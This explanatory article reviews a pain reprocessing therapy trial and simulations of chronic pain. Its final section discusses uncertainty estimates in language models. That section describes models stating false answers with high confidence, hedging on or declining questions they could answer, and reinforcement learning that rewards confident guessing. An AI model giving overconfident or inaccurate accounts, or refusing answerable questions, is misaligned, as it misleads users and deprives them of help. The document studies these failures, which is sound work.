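Chronic pain that comes from a mistaken interpretation should improve if the interpretation changes. Pain reprocessing therapy tries to change it by teaching patients that their brain is producing a false alarm and their back is not in danger. *Hacking the Predictive Mind* compares such pain to a faulty warning light in a car. Patients who avoid bending never find out that they can bend safely, so therapists also have them make the movements they fear while reconsidering what the sensations mean.

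Ashar and colleagues tested the therapy on 151 adults in Boulder, Colorado, with back pain that had lasted ten years on average. They randomly assigned 50 to the therapy, which consisted of a one-hour assessment by a doctor over video or telephone, followed by eight one-hour sessions over four weeks. Another 51 received a placebo injection of salt water into the back. They first watched two videos explaining that placebos can relieve pain even in people who know about them, and the doctor then told them the injection was salt water. The other 50 continued with their usual care.

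The researchers counted patients as pain-free or nearly so if they rated their average pain over the past week at 0 or 1 out of 10. Scimex's *Pain reprocessing therapy could help those with mild chronic back pain* summarises a follow-up five years later.

| | Therapy | Placebo | Usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pain before treatment (0–10) | 4.2 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| Average pain after treatment | 1.2 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
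| Average pain one year later | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Pain-free or nearly so after treatment | 66% | 20% | 10% |
| Pain-free or nearly so five years later | Over half | 26% | 36% |

Psychological treatments for chronic back pain rarely reduce pain this much. The 66 percent would be higher if it excluded the five people who dropped out before their first session. The difference from usual care was 56 percentage points after treatment, but it narrowed over time, and by the fifth year over a third of the usual-care group had also recovered. That group had received a self-help workbook for chronic pain after the first comparison, and anyone in the trial could seek other treatment later, so the five-year figures do not compare the therapy with an untreated group.

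Before and after treatment, a device also stretched patients' lower backs by set amounts while they lay in a brain scanner. The pain this caused fell 13 points more in the therapy group than in the placebo group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Because the stretches were the same each time, this suggests a change in how the nervous system processed the input or in how patients described the pain.

### What recovery shows about the cause

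Twenty patients in the therapy group had earlier spine scans. All 20 scans showed at least one abnormality, and half showed four or more. The doctor who assessed the patients judged that none of these abnormalities was causing pain. If patients like these recover while their discs stay the same, an abnormal disc is not enough to keep a back hurting. The trial did not include new scans, but four weeks of talking and movement would be unlikely to repair a spine.

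Recovery does not prove that the tissue was undamaged. Morphine relieves the pain of a broken leg, and the heat experiments that Ramne and Sensinger reuse showed that expectations change pain even when the skin is hot. A change of belief could likewise reduce pain that comes partly from a damaged joint. The trial supports the claim that something the therapy changes helps maintain the pain, but it does not show what started the pain, perhaps ten years earlier.

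The therapy may not have worked by changing patients' beliefs. Patients in the therapy group who became less convinced that pain meant injury tended to have larger reductions in pain (a correlation of 0.44). Ashar and colleagues found that the early change in this belief statistically accounted for the therapy's later effect on pain at most follow-ups. But when they reversed the analysis, early pain relief accounted equally well for the later change in belief, perhaps because people whose backs stop hurting have good reason to stop thinking they are injured. The researchers had not specified either analysis in advance.

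Patients knew which treatment they were getting, and the main outcome was their own rating of pain. After a month of learning to regard the sensations as harmless, a patient might rate them lower without feeling much less pain. The brain scans are some evidence against this, since two regions responded less to the stretching in the therapy group than in the placebo group. But these effects were modest, and the researchers used a one-sided test, which makes it easier to find a difference in the direction they expected. The groups also differed in more than what they learned about pain, since the therapy involved nine hours with attentive experts and the placebo involved two videos and a single appointment.

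The participants were well educated, physically active and mostly white, with low to moderate pain. One of the two therapists had founded a pain psychology centre, and the assessing doctor co-owned a company that sold his books on the subject. Their expertise and enthusiasm may have produced better results than an ordinary clinic could.

No other group has yet repeated the result in a full trial. *Exposure-based Interventions* lists as evidence for the therapy only this trial and pilot studies in migraine and fibromyalgia. *Auditory Hyperresponsivity in Chronic Back Pain* adds new measurements, but from the same trial. Ashar told Behounek (2026), in *Pain Reprocessing Therapy Reduces Chronic Back Pain for Years, Study Finds*, that the participants had been too similar to one another and that the control group could be better. A second trial meant to address both problems had collected at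 least some results but was still unpublished. University of Colorado, Denver's *Psychological Options for Wellness and Recovery (POWeR) Trial for Veterans* describes a third trial, with 360 participants, which will compare the therapy with both cognitive behavioural therapy and usual care. The comparison with cognitive behavioural therapy is more demanding because both treatments give patients time with a therapist.

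Related treatments provide some independent support. In cognitive functional therapy, physiotherapists also change how patients understand their pain and guide them through movements they fear. In a large trial, it reduced pain and disability more than usual care did, and the benefit was still present after three years. By contrast, another treatment based on feared movements improved patients' functioning more than conventional coping-focused therapy did but did not reduce the intensity of their pain any further, which suggests that people can learn that movement is safe and still be in pain.

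### When the examination misses the damage

The strongest objection to calling any of this pain a false alarm is that doctors may have failed to find the injury. An examination is also a proxy for the state of the tissues, and it can miss injuries too. For example, radiologists look for a bright spot on an MRI scan that marks a tear in the outer ring of a disc. *Diagnostic evidence in suspected discogenic low back pain* cites a meta-analysis in which this sign had a sensitivity of 49 percent and a specificity of 89 percent, so it was present in about half of the positive cases and 11 percent of the negative ones. The absence of the spot has a likelihood ratio of 0.58, so a scan without it would lower a 50 percent chance of disc pain only to 37 percent.

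Even these figures depend on knowing which discs cause pain. Another meta-analysis of the same sign relied mainly on discography, in which a doctor injects fluid into a disc and asks whether this reproduces the patient's usual pain. The result depends partly on the patient's report, which a sensitised nervous system could distort.

Fibromyalgia causes pain in many parts of the body, and ordinary examinations find no damage that would explain it. But standard nerve conduction tests measure large, fast fibres and cannot detect damage to the small fibres that carry pain. Counting the small fibres in a skin sample can reveal this damage. *Objective evidence that small-fiber polyneuropathy underlies some illnesses currently labeled as fibromyalgia* (Oaklander, Herzog and colleagues, 2013) reported that skin samples met the criteria for small-fibre nerve damage in 41 percent of 27 patients with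 fibromyalgia and 3 percent of 30 comparison subjects. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the prevalence of small fiber pathology in fibromyalgia* (Grayston, Czanner and colleagues, 2019) pooled later studies and estimated that about half of patients have some such abnormality.

Those patients did have something wrong with their nerves, but the missing fibres may not be the cause of their pain. McDermott's patients with SCN9A insensitivity also had few or no nerve endings in the skin of the leg, and they felt no pain at all. Changes in the brain might even cause the fibre loss. In *Reduced intraepidermal nerve fiber density after a sustained increase in insular glutamate*, Harte, Clauw and colleagues (2017) raised the level of glutamate in one brain region in rats for six weeks. The rats became more sensitive to pain and lost small fibres in their uninjured paws. It is unknown whether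 the same thing happens in people. About half of people with fibromyalgia have no detectable loss of small fibres, so fibre loss does not account for the condition as a whole.

The discovery still matters for treatment because small-fibre damage can result from diabetes or an immune disease, which doctors can treat. Doctors who have already decided that the pain is a false alarm will not look for either. Ashar told Behounek that widespread pain, or pain that varies from day to day, suggests a role for the brain. Inflammatory arthritis can also affect many joints and flare up unpredictably, so these clues cannot replace a search for disease.

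Patients often hear "nothing is wrong with your back" as an accusation that they invented the pain. But pain is an experience, and it can be real even when the back is perfectly healthy. As Ashar says in the interview, "All pain is real." Patients who feel disbelieved may stop reporting new symptoms, and doctors who disbelieve them may stop investigating. People with endometriosis often wait years for a diagnosis, partly because scans can miss the tissue and partly because doctors dismiss severe period pain as normal. Assuming that pain must come from damage is harmful too. Someone who learns from a scan that their spine is "degenerating" may give up exercise or agree to an operation because of a disc that looks like most other people's.

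People with painful diabetic neuropathy can feel burning in an uninjured foot and also fail to feel a wound. They don't need to avoid every walk because of the burning, but ignoring the foot could lead to an ulcer. *Exposure-based Interventions* advises therapists to help these patients test their exaggerated fears about movement while keeping the precautions that protect the foot, such as suitable shoes. A small study of this approach found only slight changes in activity and disability, none statistically significant, and many participants dropped out.

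## Models in which a belief in injury outlasts the injury

A doctor who finds nothing wrong with a painful back cannot be certain that the back is healthy. In a simulation, the programmer decides whether the body is injured, so anyone can check the agent's belief against the truth. Researchers have built agents that estimate a body's hidden state from imperfect sensations, and under some settings these agents keep believing in an injury that is not there. The models can show what would be enough to sustain a false belief, though not why a particular patient hurts.

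### Sensations that carry no information

Eckert, Pabst and Endres (2022), in *A Bayesian model for chronic pain*, treat pain as a conclusion that an observer draws about the body. Their hidden Markov model has two states, labelled pain and no pain. The observer never sees the state, which can change at each step with fixed probabilities. At each step the observer receives a noxious or harmless sensation, and each state produces noxious sensations at its own rate. Despite its label, the pain state indicates whether the body is intact. The observer's belief in that state, expressed as a probability, represents felt pain.

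The normal and chronic agents of Petrowski and Gašić use an adapted version of this model, with these settings:

| Probability | Normal | Chronic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting belief in pain | 0.223 | 0.777 |
| Pain at the next step, if there is pain now | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Pain at the next step, if there is no pain now | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Noxious sensation in the pain state | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Noxious sensation in the no-pain state | 0.1 | 0.6 |

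The original paper uses the same probabilities for the sensations, and the same 0.7 chance of leaving the pain state in the normal version and of entering it in the chronic version. It uses different starting beliefs, 0.2 and 0.9, but this hardly matters because a chronic belief that starts at 0.9 settles to 0.78 within two steps, even before the observer considers any sensations.

Without any sensations, belief in the normal version settles at the value b that the transitions leave unchanged:

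b = 0.3b + 0.2(1 − b), so b = 0.2 / 0.9 ≈ 0.22.

A noxious sensation then raises it to

(0.222 × 0.8) / (0.222 × 0.8 + 0.778 × 0.1) ≈ 0.70.

Before the next sensation, the observer allows for the chance that the state has changed, which lowers the belief to 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.27. If the next sensation is harmless, the belief becomes

(0.27 × 0.2) / (0.27 × 0.2 + 0.73 × 0.9) ≈ 0.08.

In the chronic version, the belief settles where b = 0.8b + 0.7(1 − b), which gives 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78. A noxious sensation multiplies the probability of both states by 0.6 and a harmless one multiplies both by 0.4, so neither changes the belief. Even an endless run of noxious sensations would raise the normal observer's belief in pain only to about 0.75, which is below the level where the chronic observer's belief settles.

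The ratio of 1 describes how the chronic observer interprets sensations, which may themselves be informative. In one simulation, Eckert and colleagues gave both observers noxious sensations for the first five of 20 steps and harmless ones from steps 12 to 18. The normal observer's belief in injury rose and fell with the sensations, while the chronic observer's stayed high throughout. This is a fault of interpretation, so a better sensor would not correct it.

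Learning can make the fault worse. After each run of sensations, the original observers revise their settings by dividing each sensation between the pain and no-pain states in proportion to their current belief. Suppose, for illustration, that the chronic observer's expectations for each state rest on 20 past sensations, 8 of them harmless, and that ten more harmless sensations arrive. With its belief in pain at 0.78, the observer assigns 7.8 of them to the pain state and 2.2 to the no-pain state. The expected share of harmless sensations rises from 40 to 57 percent in the pain state, but only to 46 percent in the no-pain state. A harmless sensation is now weak evidence of pain, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Eckert and colleagues compare this kind of learning to allodynia, in which a light touch hurts.

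The transitions can also undo the effect of good evidence by returning the belief to its long-run level. An appendix to *A Bayesian model for chronic pain* shows that the belief stays at a given level in the long run if the chance of leaving the pain state, multiplied by the belief in pain, equals the chance of entering it, multiplied by the belief in no pain. Many pairs of values satisfy this condition for a belief of 0.7, including a 0.3 chance of leaving with a 0.7 chance of entering, and 0.15 with 0.35. A treatment that moved a patient from one pair to the other would change how long each episode of pain seemed likely to last, but not the level to which the belief returns.

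Eckert and colleagues then simulated exposure therapy, in which patients gradually make the movements they fear, as ten sessions of harmless sensation spread over 50 steps. If the observer interprets sensations as the normal one does, a single harmless sensation lowers the belief in injury from 0.70 to 0.34, although the transitions then raise it again. The sessions have little effect if the observer interprets sensations as the chronic one does. They suggest that some patients may need to relearn what their sensations mean before exposure can help.

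The model does not explain how a normal observer turns into a chronic one. Eckert and colleagues chose the chronic settings by hand to produce a persistent belief, and they mention early injuries and overprotective parents as possible causes without simulating either.

### Choosing whether to test an injury

Eckert's observers receive sensations whatever they do, but a person with a sore knee can find out more by bending it. Mahajan and colleagues include this choice in their model of the patient who may be injured and has to decide whether to go out for groceries. Going out and resting are final decisions that end the episode. Before making one, the patient can probe the injury or simply wait, as many times as seems worthwhile. Each option has a utility, a number for how good or bad it is:

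| Option | If injured | If healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Go out | −400 | +100 |
| Rest | +100 | −100 |
| Probe the injury | −4 | 0 |
| Wait | −0.5 | −0.5 |

If b is the patient's belief in the injury, the expected utilities of the two final decisions are

going out: 100(1 − b) − 400b = 100 − 500b
resting: 100b − 100(1 − b) = 200b − 100.

Resting and going out are equally good when 700b = 200, so resting is better once the belief b exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29. As with the animal that hears a noise, the threshold depends on the ratio of the losses from the two possible mistakes. It is well below one half because going out injured is a worse mistake than resting while healthy.

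A patient at this threshold expects to lose about 43 with either choice. A patient who knew the truth could choose correctly and gain 100 in either case. Knowing the truth would therefore improve the expected result by about 143, while a single probe loses about 1 on average. This explains why people press on a bruise or test their weight on a bad ankle even though it hurts. Rubbing an injury can also relieve pain directly, but that would not explain why people bend a back that hurts more when bent.

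Probing an injury is less worthwhile if it hurts more or reveals less. Mahajan and colleagues varied the pain and the information separately and found that each affected the value of probing. Sensitisation could plausibly make probing both more painful and less informative, since a sensitised back hurts when it bends whether or not it has healed.

### How a healed agent remains convinced

Protective behaviour can prevent the observations that would show that the danger has passed. Seymour and colleagues proposed this process, information restriction, as a route to chronic pain. Someone who stops walking because a joint hurts cannot discover that walking has stopped hurting. (A filter that blocks a request likewise never observes what the request would have led to.)

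Mahajan and colleagues simulated the process with an agent that was healthy throughout. Its initial belief that it was injured was halfway between the level at which it would go out and the level at which it would rest. When the penalty for probing for an injury was 4, the agent probed, its belief in the injury fell, and it usually went out. When the penalty was 16, the agent tended to wait, its belief changed very little, and more of the 1,000 simulated episodes ended in needless rest.

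Probing a healthy limb carries no penalty in this model, so the higher penalty never applied to this agent. But the agent did not know it was healthy, and it expected a penalty in proportion to its belief that it was injured. At a belief of 0.5, it expected to lose 8 by probing instead of 2. Mahajan and colleagues interpret this expected penalty as the brief pain of testing an injury, and the belief itself as the constant background pain. On this reading, the agent's belief in the injury makes the test painful, so it avoids the test and keeps the belief.

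Waiting is a poor substitute for probing because its readings barely differ between an injured and a healthy body. The average readings from probing are 15 units apart in the two states, with a standard deviation of 15. The average readings from waiting are 5 units apart, with a standard deviation of 30. If the belief in injury starts at 0.5, five typical probes of a healthy limb would lower it to about 0.08, while five typical periods of waiting would lower it only to 0.48.

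The simulated result is less secure because the switch from probing to waiting seems to depend on waiting having almost no penalty. Information from repeated readings grows with the square of the gap divided by the standard deviation, so one probe gives as much information as 36 periods of waiting. Mahajan and colleagues say at one point that waiting has no penalty, but in their list of utilities each period lowers utility by 0.5. Waiting 36 periods would then lower it by 18, while a probe never lowers it by more than 16, so it is hard to see why an agent would prefer to wait. The wider argument depends less on this penalty, since anyone who avoids the informative test, for whatever reason, will keep a false belief for longer.

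The idea resembles an older psychological theory, the fear-avoidance model, in which fear of pain leads people to avoid activity, and the inactivity weakens the body, which helps to prolong the pain. But information restriction could prolong pain even in someone who stayed fit, if their exercise never tested the part that had been injured.

Although muscle weakness is a worse symptom of sciatica (pain that runs down the leg from an irritated nerve), patients who begin with it tend to have better outcomes than those with pain alone. Mahajan and colleagues suggest that their model might explain this, because returning strength is an unambiguous sign of recovery that patients with pain alone don't get. But they offered this explanation after the finding was known, and weakness could also be a sign of a kind of nerve injury that heals better.

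Eckert's chronic observer and Mahajan's healed agent hold the same false belief for different reasons. The observer learns nothing from the many sensations it receives, whereas the agent could learn from a probe but does not make one. Persuading a patient to bend would therefore help someone like the agent but do little for someone like the observer, who might bend repeatedly and remain just as convinced.

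### Starting with the wrong belief

An agent can also go wrong because of its initial belief. Mahajan and colleagues gave a healthy agent a high initial belief that it was injured and kept the penalty for probing at 4. The agent probed and eventually corrected the belief, but took longer the higher the belief started. By the same arithmetic as before, lowering a belief from 0.5 to 0.05 takes about six typical probes, and lowering it from 0.9 to 0.05 takes about ten. If the initial belief is so high that resting is better than probing, the agent does not test the injury at all.

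An initial belief in injury that is too low is harmful in a different way. An injured agent that started with a low belief kept probing, and accumulated more pain from probing than an agent that suspected the injury from the start. If its belief had been even lower, it would have gone out without checking.

In Ramne and Sensinger's equation, perceived pain stays closer to the expected level when the expectation is more precise. Suppose someone expects pain of 7 out of 10 but the input from the nerves is 0, and the uncertainty is 1 for the expectation and 9 for the input. Then K, the weight given to the input, is 0.1, and the perceived pain is 6.3. Ramne and Sensinger ask how people could come to hold such firm expectations, and use another layer of the model to let past experience shape them.

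Seymour and colleagues add that when the evidence is unclear, a bias towards believing in an injury can be reasonable, for the same reason that false alarms can be. Sensitisation makes the evidence less clear, because the brain has to work out how much of the incoming signal comes from the tissue and how much from its own amplification. Nerve damage can remove the evidence entirely.

### More food and negative well-being

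A false or uninformative signal does not always make behaviour worse. Petrowski and Gašić put both versions of the hidden Markov model into agents that search for food on a 7 by 7 grid. An agent scores a point for every step it spends on the food. In one environment, the food moves to a different corner every 1,250 steps of an agent's 5,000-step lifetime.

The agents use Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of the long-run reward from each action in each square. The reward they learn from is not the score but a number that Petrowski and Gašić call well-being:

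well-being = happiness − weight × belief in pain.

Happiness depends on the food and, in some agents, on how the food compares with what the agent expected. The hidden Markov model receives a noxious observation if happiness falls below zero and a harmless one otherwise.

Among agents whose happiness depended on food and expectations, the best agent without a pain signal spent an average of 2,371 steps on the moving food, compared with 3,814 for the best agent with the normal signal and 4,215 for the best with the chronic signal. But the chronic agent's well-being rose only to about zero on the food and was negative the rest of the time, so its lifetime total was negative. Petrowski and Gašić compare its behaviour to seeking relief in addiction.

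The chronic signal works as a constant penalty. The belief in injury stays at 0.78 whatever happens, so the signal cannot have helped by detecting trouble. The penalty is easiest to see in agents whose happiness depends only on food. The rewards below follow from the weights that Petrowski and Gašić report for the best agent of each type.

| Best agent | Reward on the food | Reward elsewhere | Average steps on the food |
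|---|---|---|---|
| No pain signal | 0.10 | 0 | 1,587 |
| Normal signal | 0.05 | −0.05 | 3,102 |
| Chronic signal | 0 | −0.70 | 4,143 |

An agent without a penalty neither gains nor loses anything on an empty square. When the food moves away, the old corner keeps almost all its estimated value, because each further step there lowers the estimate by no more than about 1 percent. The agent therefore lingers, and finds the new corner mainly through its programmed random moves. With a penalty, each wasted step makes the squares the agent has just tried look worse than those it has not tried recently, so it soon searches elsewhere.

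The normal signal is also uninformative in this group. Happiness that depends only on food never falls below zero, so every observation counts as harmless and the belief in pain stays at about 0.05. The normal and chronic agents therefore both have constant penalties, and the difference in their scores does not reflect how well either signal detects harm.

Petrowski and Gašić also tested agents with no pain signal whose happiness depended on how the food compared with a fixed target. The best of these spent 4,171 steps on the food, slightly more than the chronic agent in the table. Subtracting an arbitrary number at every step was therefore as useful as simulating chronic pain.

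The penalty has to suit the task. Petrowski and Gašić searched more than 300,000 combinations of settings in each environment and compared the best agents they found. Agents with the chronic signal also produced the worst results in the group that depended on food and expectations. With a weight of 0.1 on food and 1 on pain, for example, an agent would lose 0.68 at each step on the food and 0.78 elsewhere, so the food would seem only slightly better than an empty square. When the food never moved, the best normal and chronic agents did equally well, each spending about 2,295 of 2,500 steps on the food.

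Good performance is weak evidence that a signal tracks its target state. The chronic agent's signal was the same at moments of low and high happiness, yet someone who saw only the scores might conclude that this agent had the better detector of trouble.

### When remembering pain helps

Mahajan's healed agent would benefit from giving up its belief that it is injured, but in Maass's simulation of knee wear, forgetting causes the damage. The simulated agent is a floor layer who each year divides the work among eight kinds of working day. The best-paid kinds wear the knee most, and each knee has its own resistance to wear, which the agent can learn only by wearing the knee. The career ends at 65, or earlier if the worn knee can no longer do enough work.

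The agent chooses the best-paid mix of work that keeps felt strain below a limit. It feels a task's strain only while doing it, and it assumes that a task it has not tried, or has forgotten, causes none. When kneeling to lay floors becomes too painful, the agent therefore switches to the best-paid task whose strain it doesn't know, and that task may be nearly as bad. If it remembers what each task felt like, it rules out the harmful ones and reaches gentler work. If it remembers only its latest work, it returns to the heavy task an average of 6.6 times in a career.

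| Simulated floor layer | Works until age | Career output |
|---|---|---|
| Feels nothing and works at full effort | 55.2 | 33.7 |
| Feels strain but remembers only the latest work | 56.2 | 34.3 |
| Feels strain and remembers it | 59.6 | 36.1 |
| Feels nothing but avoids heavy work from the start | 61.5 | 34.4 |

An agent that did not retain even its latest reading gained no time, because the strain of one period had vanished before it planned the next. Of the 2,000 simulated bodies, 69 percent worked longer with both feeling and memory, and none worked less. In the last row, an agent that already knows which tasks are gentle can protect its knees for even longer without feeling anything. The signal and the memory let an individual learn which tasks are gentle within a single life.

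Whether a belief in injury should outlast the sensation that caused it depends on how long the damage lasts. Memory is safe here because the wear is almost entirely permanent. If the knee healed, the agent that remembers strain would not find out, because it never goes back to the heavy work. Its memory would keep it away from work it could do safely, much as a false belief keeps Mahajan's agent at home.

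Maass also simulated a care robot that lifts patients and stays in service until it loses its certification. A robot without a pain signal lasted 51.5 months and one with the signal lasted 323.3, but adding memory reduced this to 289.2. The robot has data on how much each activity loads each joint, so a reading from a worn joint is enough to identify which activities to avoid, including ones it has never done. The joints also never recover, so the current reading already reflects the worst wear so far. Memory therefore added no useful information and made the robot too cautious. It spent 44 percent of its day on the gentlest activity, compared with 24 percent without memory, and its total output also fell.

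According to Maass, a pain signal is worth having only if the individual cannot predict the danger, avoiding it takes little sacrifice and ignoring it does serious harm. A simulated rover failed the first condition, because its wear followed predictably from its workload. Working more gently gained it 181 months, and the signal added only 15. A fleet of machines met all three conditions. Each machine had a hidden weakness that made one of eight similar jobs dangerous for it, and a third accident destroyed it. Agents trained with both signal and memory lost 15 percent of their machines, compared with 55 percent without the signal and 53 percent without the memory.

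The results for trained floor layers were less favourable to memory. These agents had practised on about 20,000 simulated lives, so they had already learned much about which work was hard on the knees. The signal gained them only 0.65 years and slightly reduced their output, and removing the memory did not make them do worse. They could still see a five-year summary of past strain, which might have served as a memory. Removing that too made them do better, contrary to Maass's prediction. Maass suspects that the agents learned more easily with fewer inputs. In the fleet, a different training method also produced agents that did well without a separate memory, apparently because they could tell what to avoid from their previous actions and current sensations.

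Workplace rules can also replace the signal. When Maass limited how much every floor layer could kneel, the agents with feeling and memory worked about one year less on average than those without, and 44 percent of the agents with feeling and memory lost time. Maass argues that this comparison is unfair because the limit came from the behaviour of real floor layers, who can feel their knees. The result still fits Brand's experience that safer habits can partly replace pain.

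### What data from people could test

All these results come from simulations, and none of the models has been fitted to measurements of patients. Each shows that a mechanism could produce a lasting belief in injury, or a useful memory of strain, but not that it does so in people. Pain reprocessing therapy combines new interpretations of pain with practice of feared movements, which is consistent with several of the models, so its success is not evidence for one of them over the others.

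Eckert and colleagues propose applying heat of known intensity to patients and healthy volunteers and asking how much each stimulus hurts. Researchers could then estimate each person's expectations, interpretation of sensations and beliefs about how long pain lasts, and see which of the three differs most between the groups. The main difficulty is that the model's input is nociceptor activity, and temperature is only a substitute for it. If a patient's nociceptors were sensitised, researchers might mistake a stronger input for a faulty interpretation. The full model would also have to predict the ratings better than simpler models do.

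*Forward and reverse engineering the pain system*, a 2025 review, describes simulations in which an instinctive tendency to withdraw made learning safer but reduced the rewards an agent collected. The simulations suggested that the tendency should be stronger when an agent is uncertain, and researchers then tested that prediction on people in a behavioural task.

To study information restriction, Mahajan and colleagues suggest following people with a torn anterior cruciate ligament, which helps stabilise the knee. Doctors can examine this injury separately from the pain. Researchers could repeatedly ask patients how likely it is that their knee is still injured, record which movements they avoid and examine the knee. Among patients whose knees had healed equally well, those who avoided the movements that reveal most about the knee should keep believing in the injury for longest. Because people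 in more pain may also avoid more movements, a stronger test would be to randomly assign some patients to try those movements and others to do equally demanding exercise that reveals little about the knee.

Such a study could also test whether background pain corresponds to a belief in injury. Mahajan and colleagues point out that if informative movements relieved this pain directly, the pain might instead reflect how good the patient's overall prospects are. Seymour and colleagues predict that people who become more sensitive to punishment after an injury are more likely to develop chronic pain, which researchers could test by following patients from the time of injury. Seymour and colleagues also predict that a virtual-reality illusion of injury could cause lasting pain without input from nociceptors.

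Real floor layers spend about 41 percent of the day in positions that load the knees. In Maass's model, the figure is 62 percent for agents that feel nothing, about 49 percent for those that feel strain, and 50 percent for those that also remember it. Because the last two figures are so close, time spent in these positions cannot show whether memory matters. Work records that followed individuals for years could, because workers who forget the strain should return to the tasks that hurt them more often than workers who remember it.

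## Uncertainty estimates in language models

A language model can write a false statement as fluently as a true one, so its style gives readers little warning of a mistake. An uncertainty estimate should supply that warning. Researchers can test the estimate by asking the model questions whose answers they already know, much as programmers check a simulated agent's belief that it is injured. These tests reveal missed detections, in which the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, and false alarms, in which it hedges on or declines to answer a question it could have answered correctly.

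### From token probabilities to probes

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. This estimate takes almost no extra computing, but it mixes uncertainty about the facts with uncertainty about the wording. If a model always names Paris as the capital of France but is equally likely to write "Paris" or "It's Paris", each version has a probability of only one half.

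A user can instead ask the model how confident it is. The model generates a number as it does any other text, so the number may not match the token probabilities. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reviews research in which stated confidence tended to be too high, possibly because models imitate how people express certainty.

Another approach is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. The best-known measure of agreement is semantic entropy, and *HalluScan* (2026) describes how to compute it. A second model groups answers that imply each other, so that two wordings of one fact count as the same answer. If p_k is the share of answers in group k, then

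semantic entropy = −Σ p_k log p_k.

Semantic entropy is zero if every answer means the same thing, and it rises as the answers spread over more meanings. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Three different answers give a semantic entropy of log 3, or about 1.1, the highest possible value for three samples, so a high score would have flagged the error.

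Generating many answers to every question takes a lot of computation. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) presents a statistical method that achieves the same performance with 41 percent fewer answers on average. Probes avoid generating repeated answers. A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input, which are the numbers inside the model as it processes a question. The probes in *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) estimate from a single internal state how much the model's answers would vary.

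Other probes test for signs that a question has no answer. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that a model's activations can contain this information even when the model invents an answer. In such cases the signal is present but doesn't stop the model from answering, much as people with pain asymbolia feel pain but aren't driven to avoid it.

### Calibration and discrimination

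A language model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are correct. Discrimination is how well the model's confidence ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random ranking scores 0.5, and perfect ranking scores 1.

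Suppose three models each answer 100 questions and get 60 right.

| Invented model | Confidence in its 60 correct answers | Confidence in its 40 wrong answers | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% for all | 60% for all | Yes | 0.5 |
| B | 99% for all | 95% for all | No | 1 |
| C | 90% for 45, 30% for 15 | 90% for 5, 30% for 35 | Yes | 0.81 |

Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for correct and wrong answers, so users can't use it to identify particular mistakes. Model B is badly calibrated, since every answer it gives with 95 percent confidence is wrong, but a user could avoid every mistake by rejecting answers below 97 percent confidence. Rescaling would calibrate Model B's confidence but could not make Model A's informative. Model C is calibrated, and its confidence also helps users identify mistakes, because a confidence of 30 percent is 3.5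 times as common among its wrong answers as among its correct ones.

A well-calibrated model can still make many false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point out that a model that is wrong every time is perfectly calibrated if it reports 0 percent confidence in each answer. A model that is always right but always reports 0 percent confidence has the worst possible calibration.

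### How training can separate confidence from correctness

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. Its penalty for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, which favours calibration. Suppose a model gives 90 percent probability to tokens that are correct 70 percent of the time, and 10 percent to the only alternative. Its average penalty is about 0.76. Lowering the 90 percent to 70 percent would reduce the penalty to about 0.61, so training pushes the probability towards the true frequency.

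Developers then adjust the model in post-training so that it follows instructions and gives better answers. They often use reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more likely. Suppose that, for a certain kind of question, a model gives answer A a probability of 60 percent and answer B 40 percent, and that these are the true chances of each being correct. If it answers in those proportions, it is right 0.6² + 0.4², or 52 percent, of the time. If it always answers A, it is right 60 percent of the time. A reward for correct answers therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100 percent, although A is still wrong 40 percent of the time. Repeated answers also agree more often, so semantic entropy falls.

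*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a theory of when models are calibrated. The theory predicts calibration after training with the logarithmic penalty, but neither predicts nor rules it out after reinforcement learning. Step-by-step reasoning can also disrupt calibration. The theory requires that a model's probabilities for the possible answers be predictable before it writes the first token, but a model that works through a problem may not reach an answer until the end.

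OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 found that after pretraining, the probabilities the model gave its answers to multiple-choice questions closely matched how often those answers were correct. The match was much weaker after reinforcement learning. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that calibration can get worse in this way even when accuracy improves.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compared three training methods on Qwen3-4B, a small model whose original training had ended with reinforcement learning. Training it further on examples of correct answers restored its calibration. More reinforcement learning made it more accurate but left its discrimination about the same, with an AUROC of 0.809. It also narrowed the gap between average confidence and accuracy, but only by raising accuracy. For example, if a model is always 95 percent confident, raising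 its accuracy from 60 to 70 percent shrinks the gap from 35 points to 25 without making its confidence more informative.

The format of a conversation also affects how confident a model is. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion* describes an experiment in which models were more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented as the user's. In early results on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 very hard questions, all models scored below 30 percent and most had calibration errors above 70 percent.

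### Why tests reward guessing

Researchers call a plausible falsehood from a language model a hallucination. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining would produce hallucinations even if the training text contained no errors. Their proof treats the model as a judge of whether statements are valid. The judge accepts a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability, and it faces an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. They show that

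share of errors in the model's output ≥ 2 × share of statements misjudged − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid responses, E is the number of possible errors and δ measures miscalibration. For a birthday, V/E is tiny, because there are 364 wrong dates and only two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the judge misjudged 30 percent of such statements and δ were zero, at least 59 percent of the model's output would be wrong.

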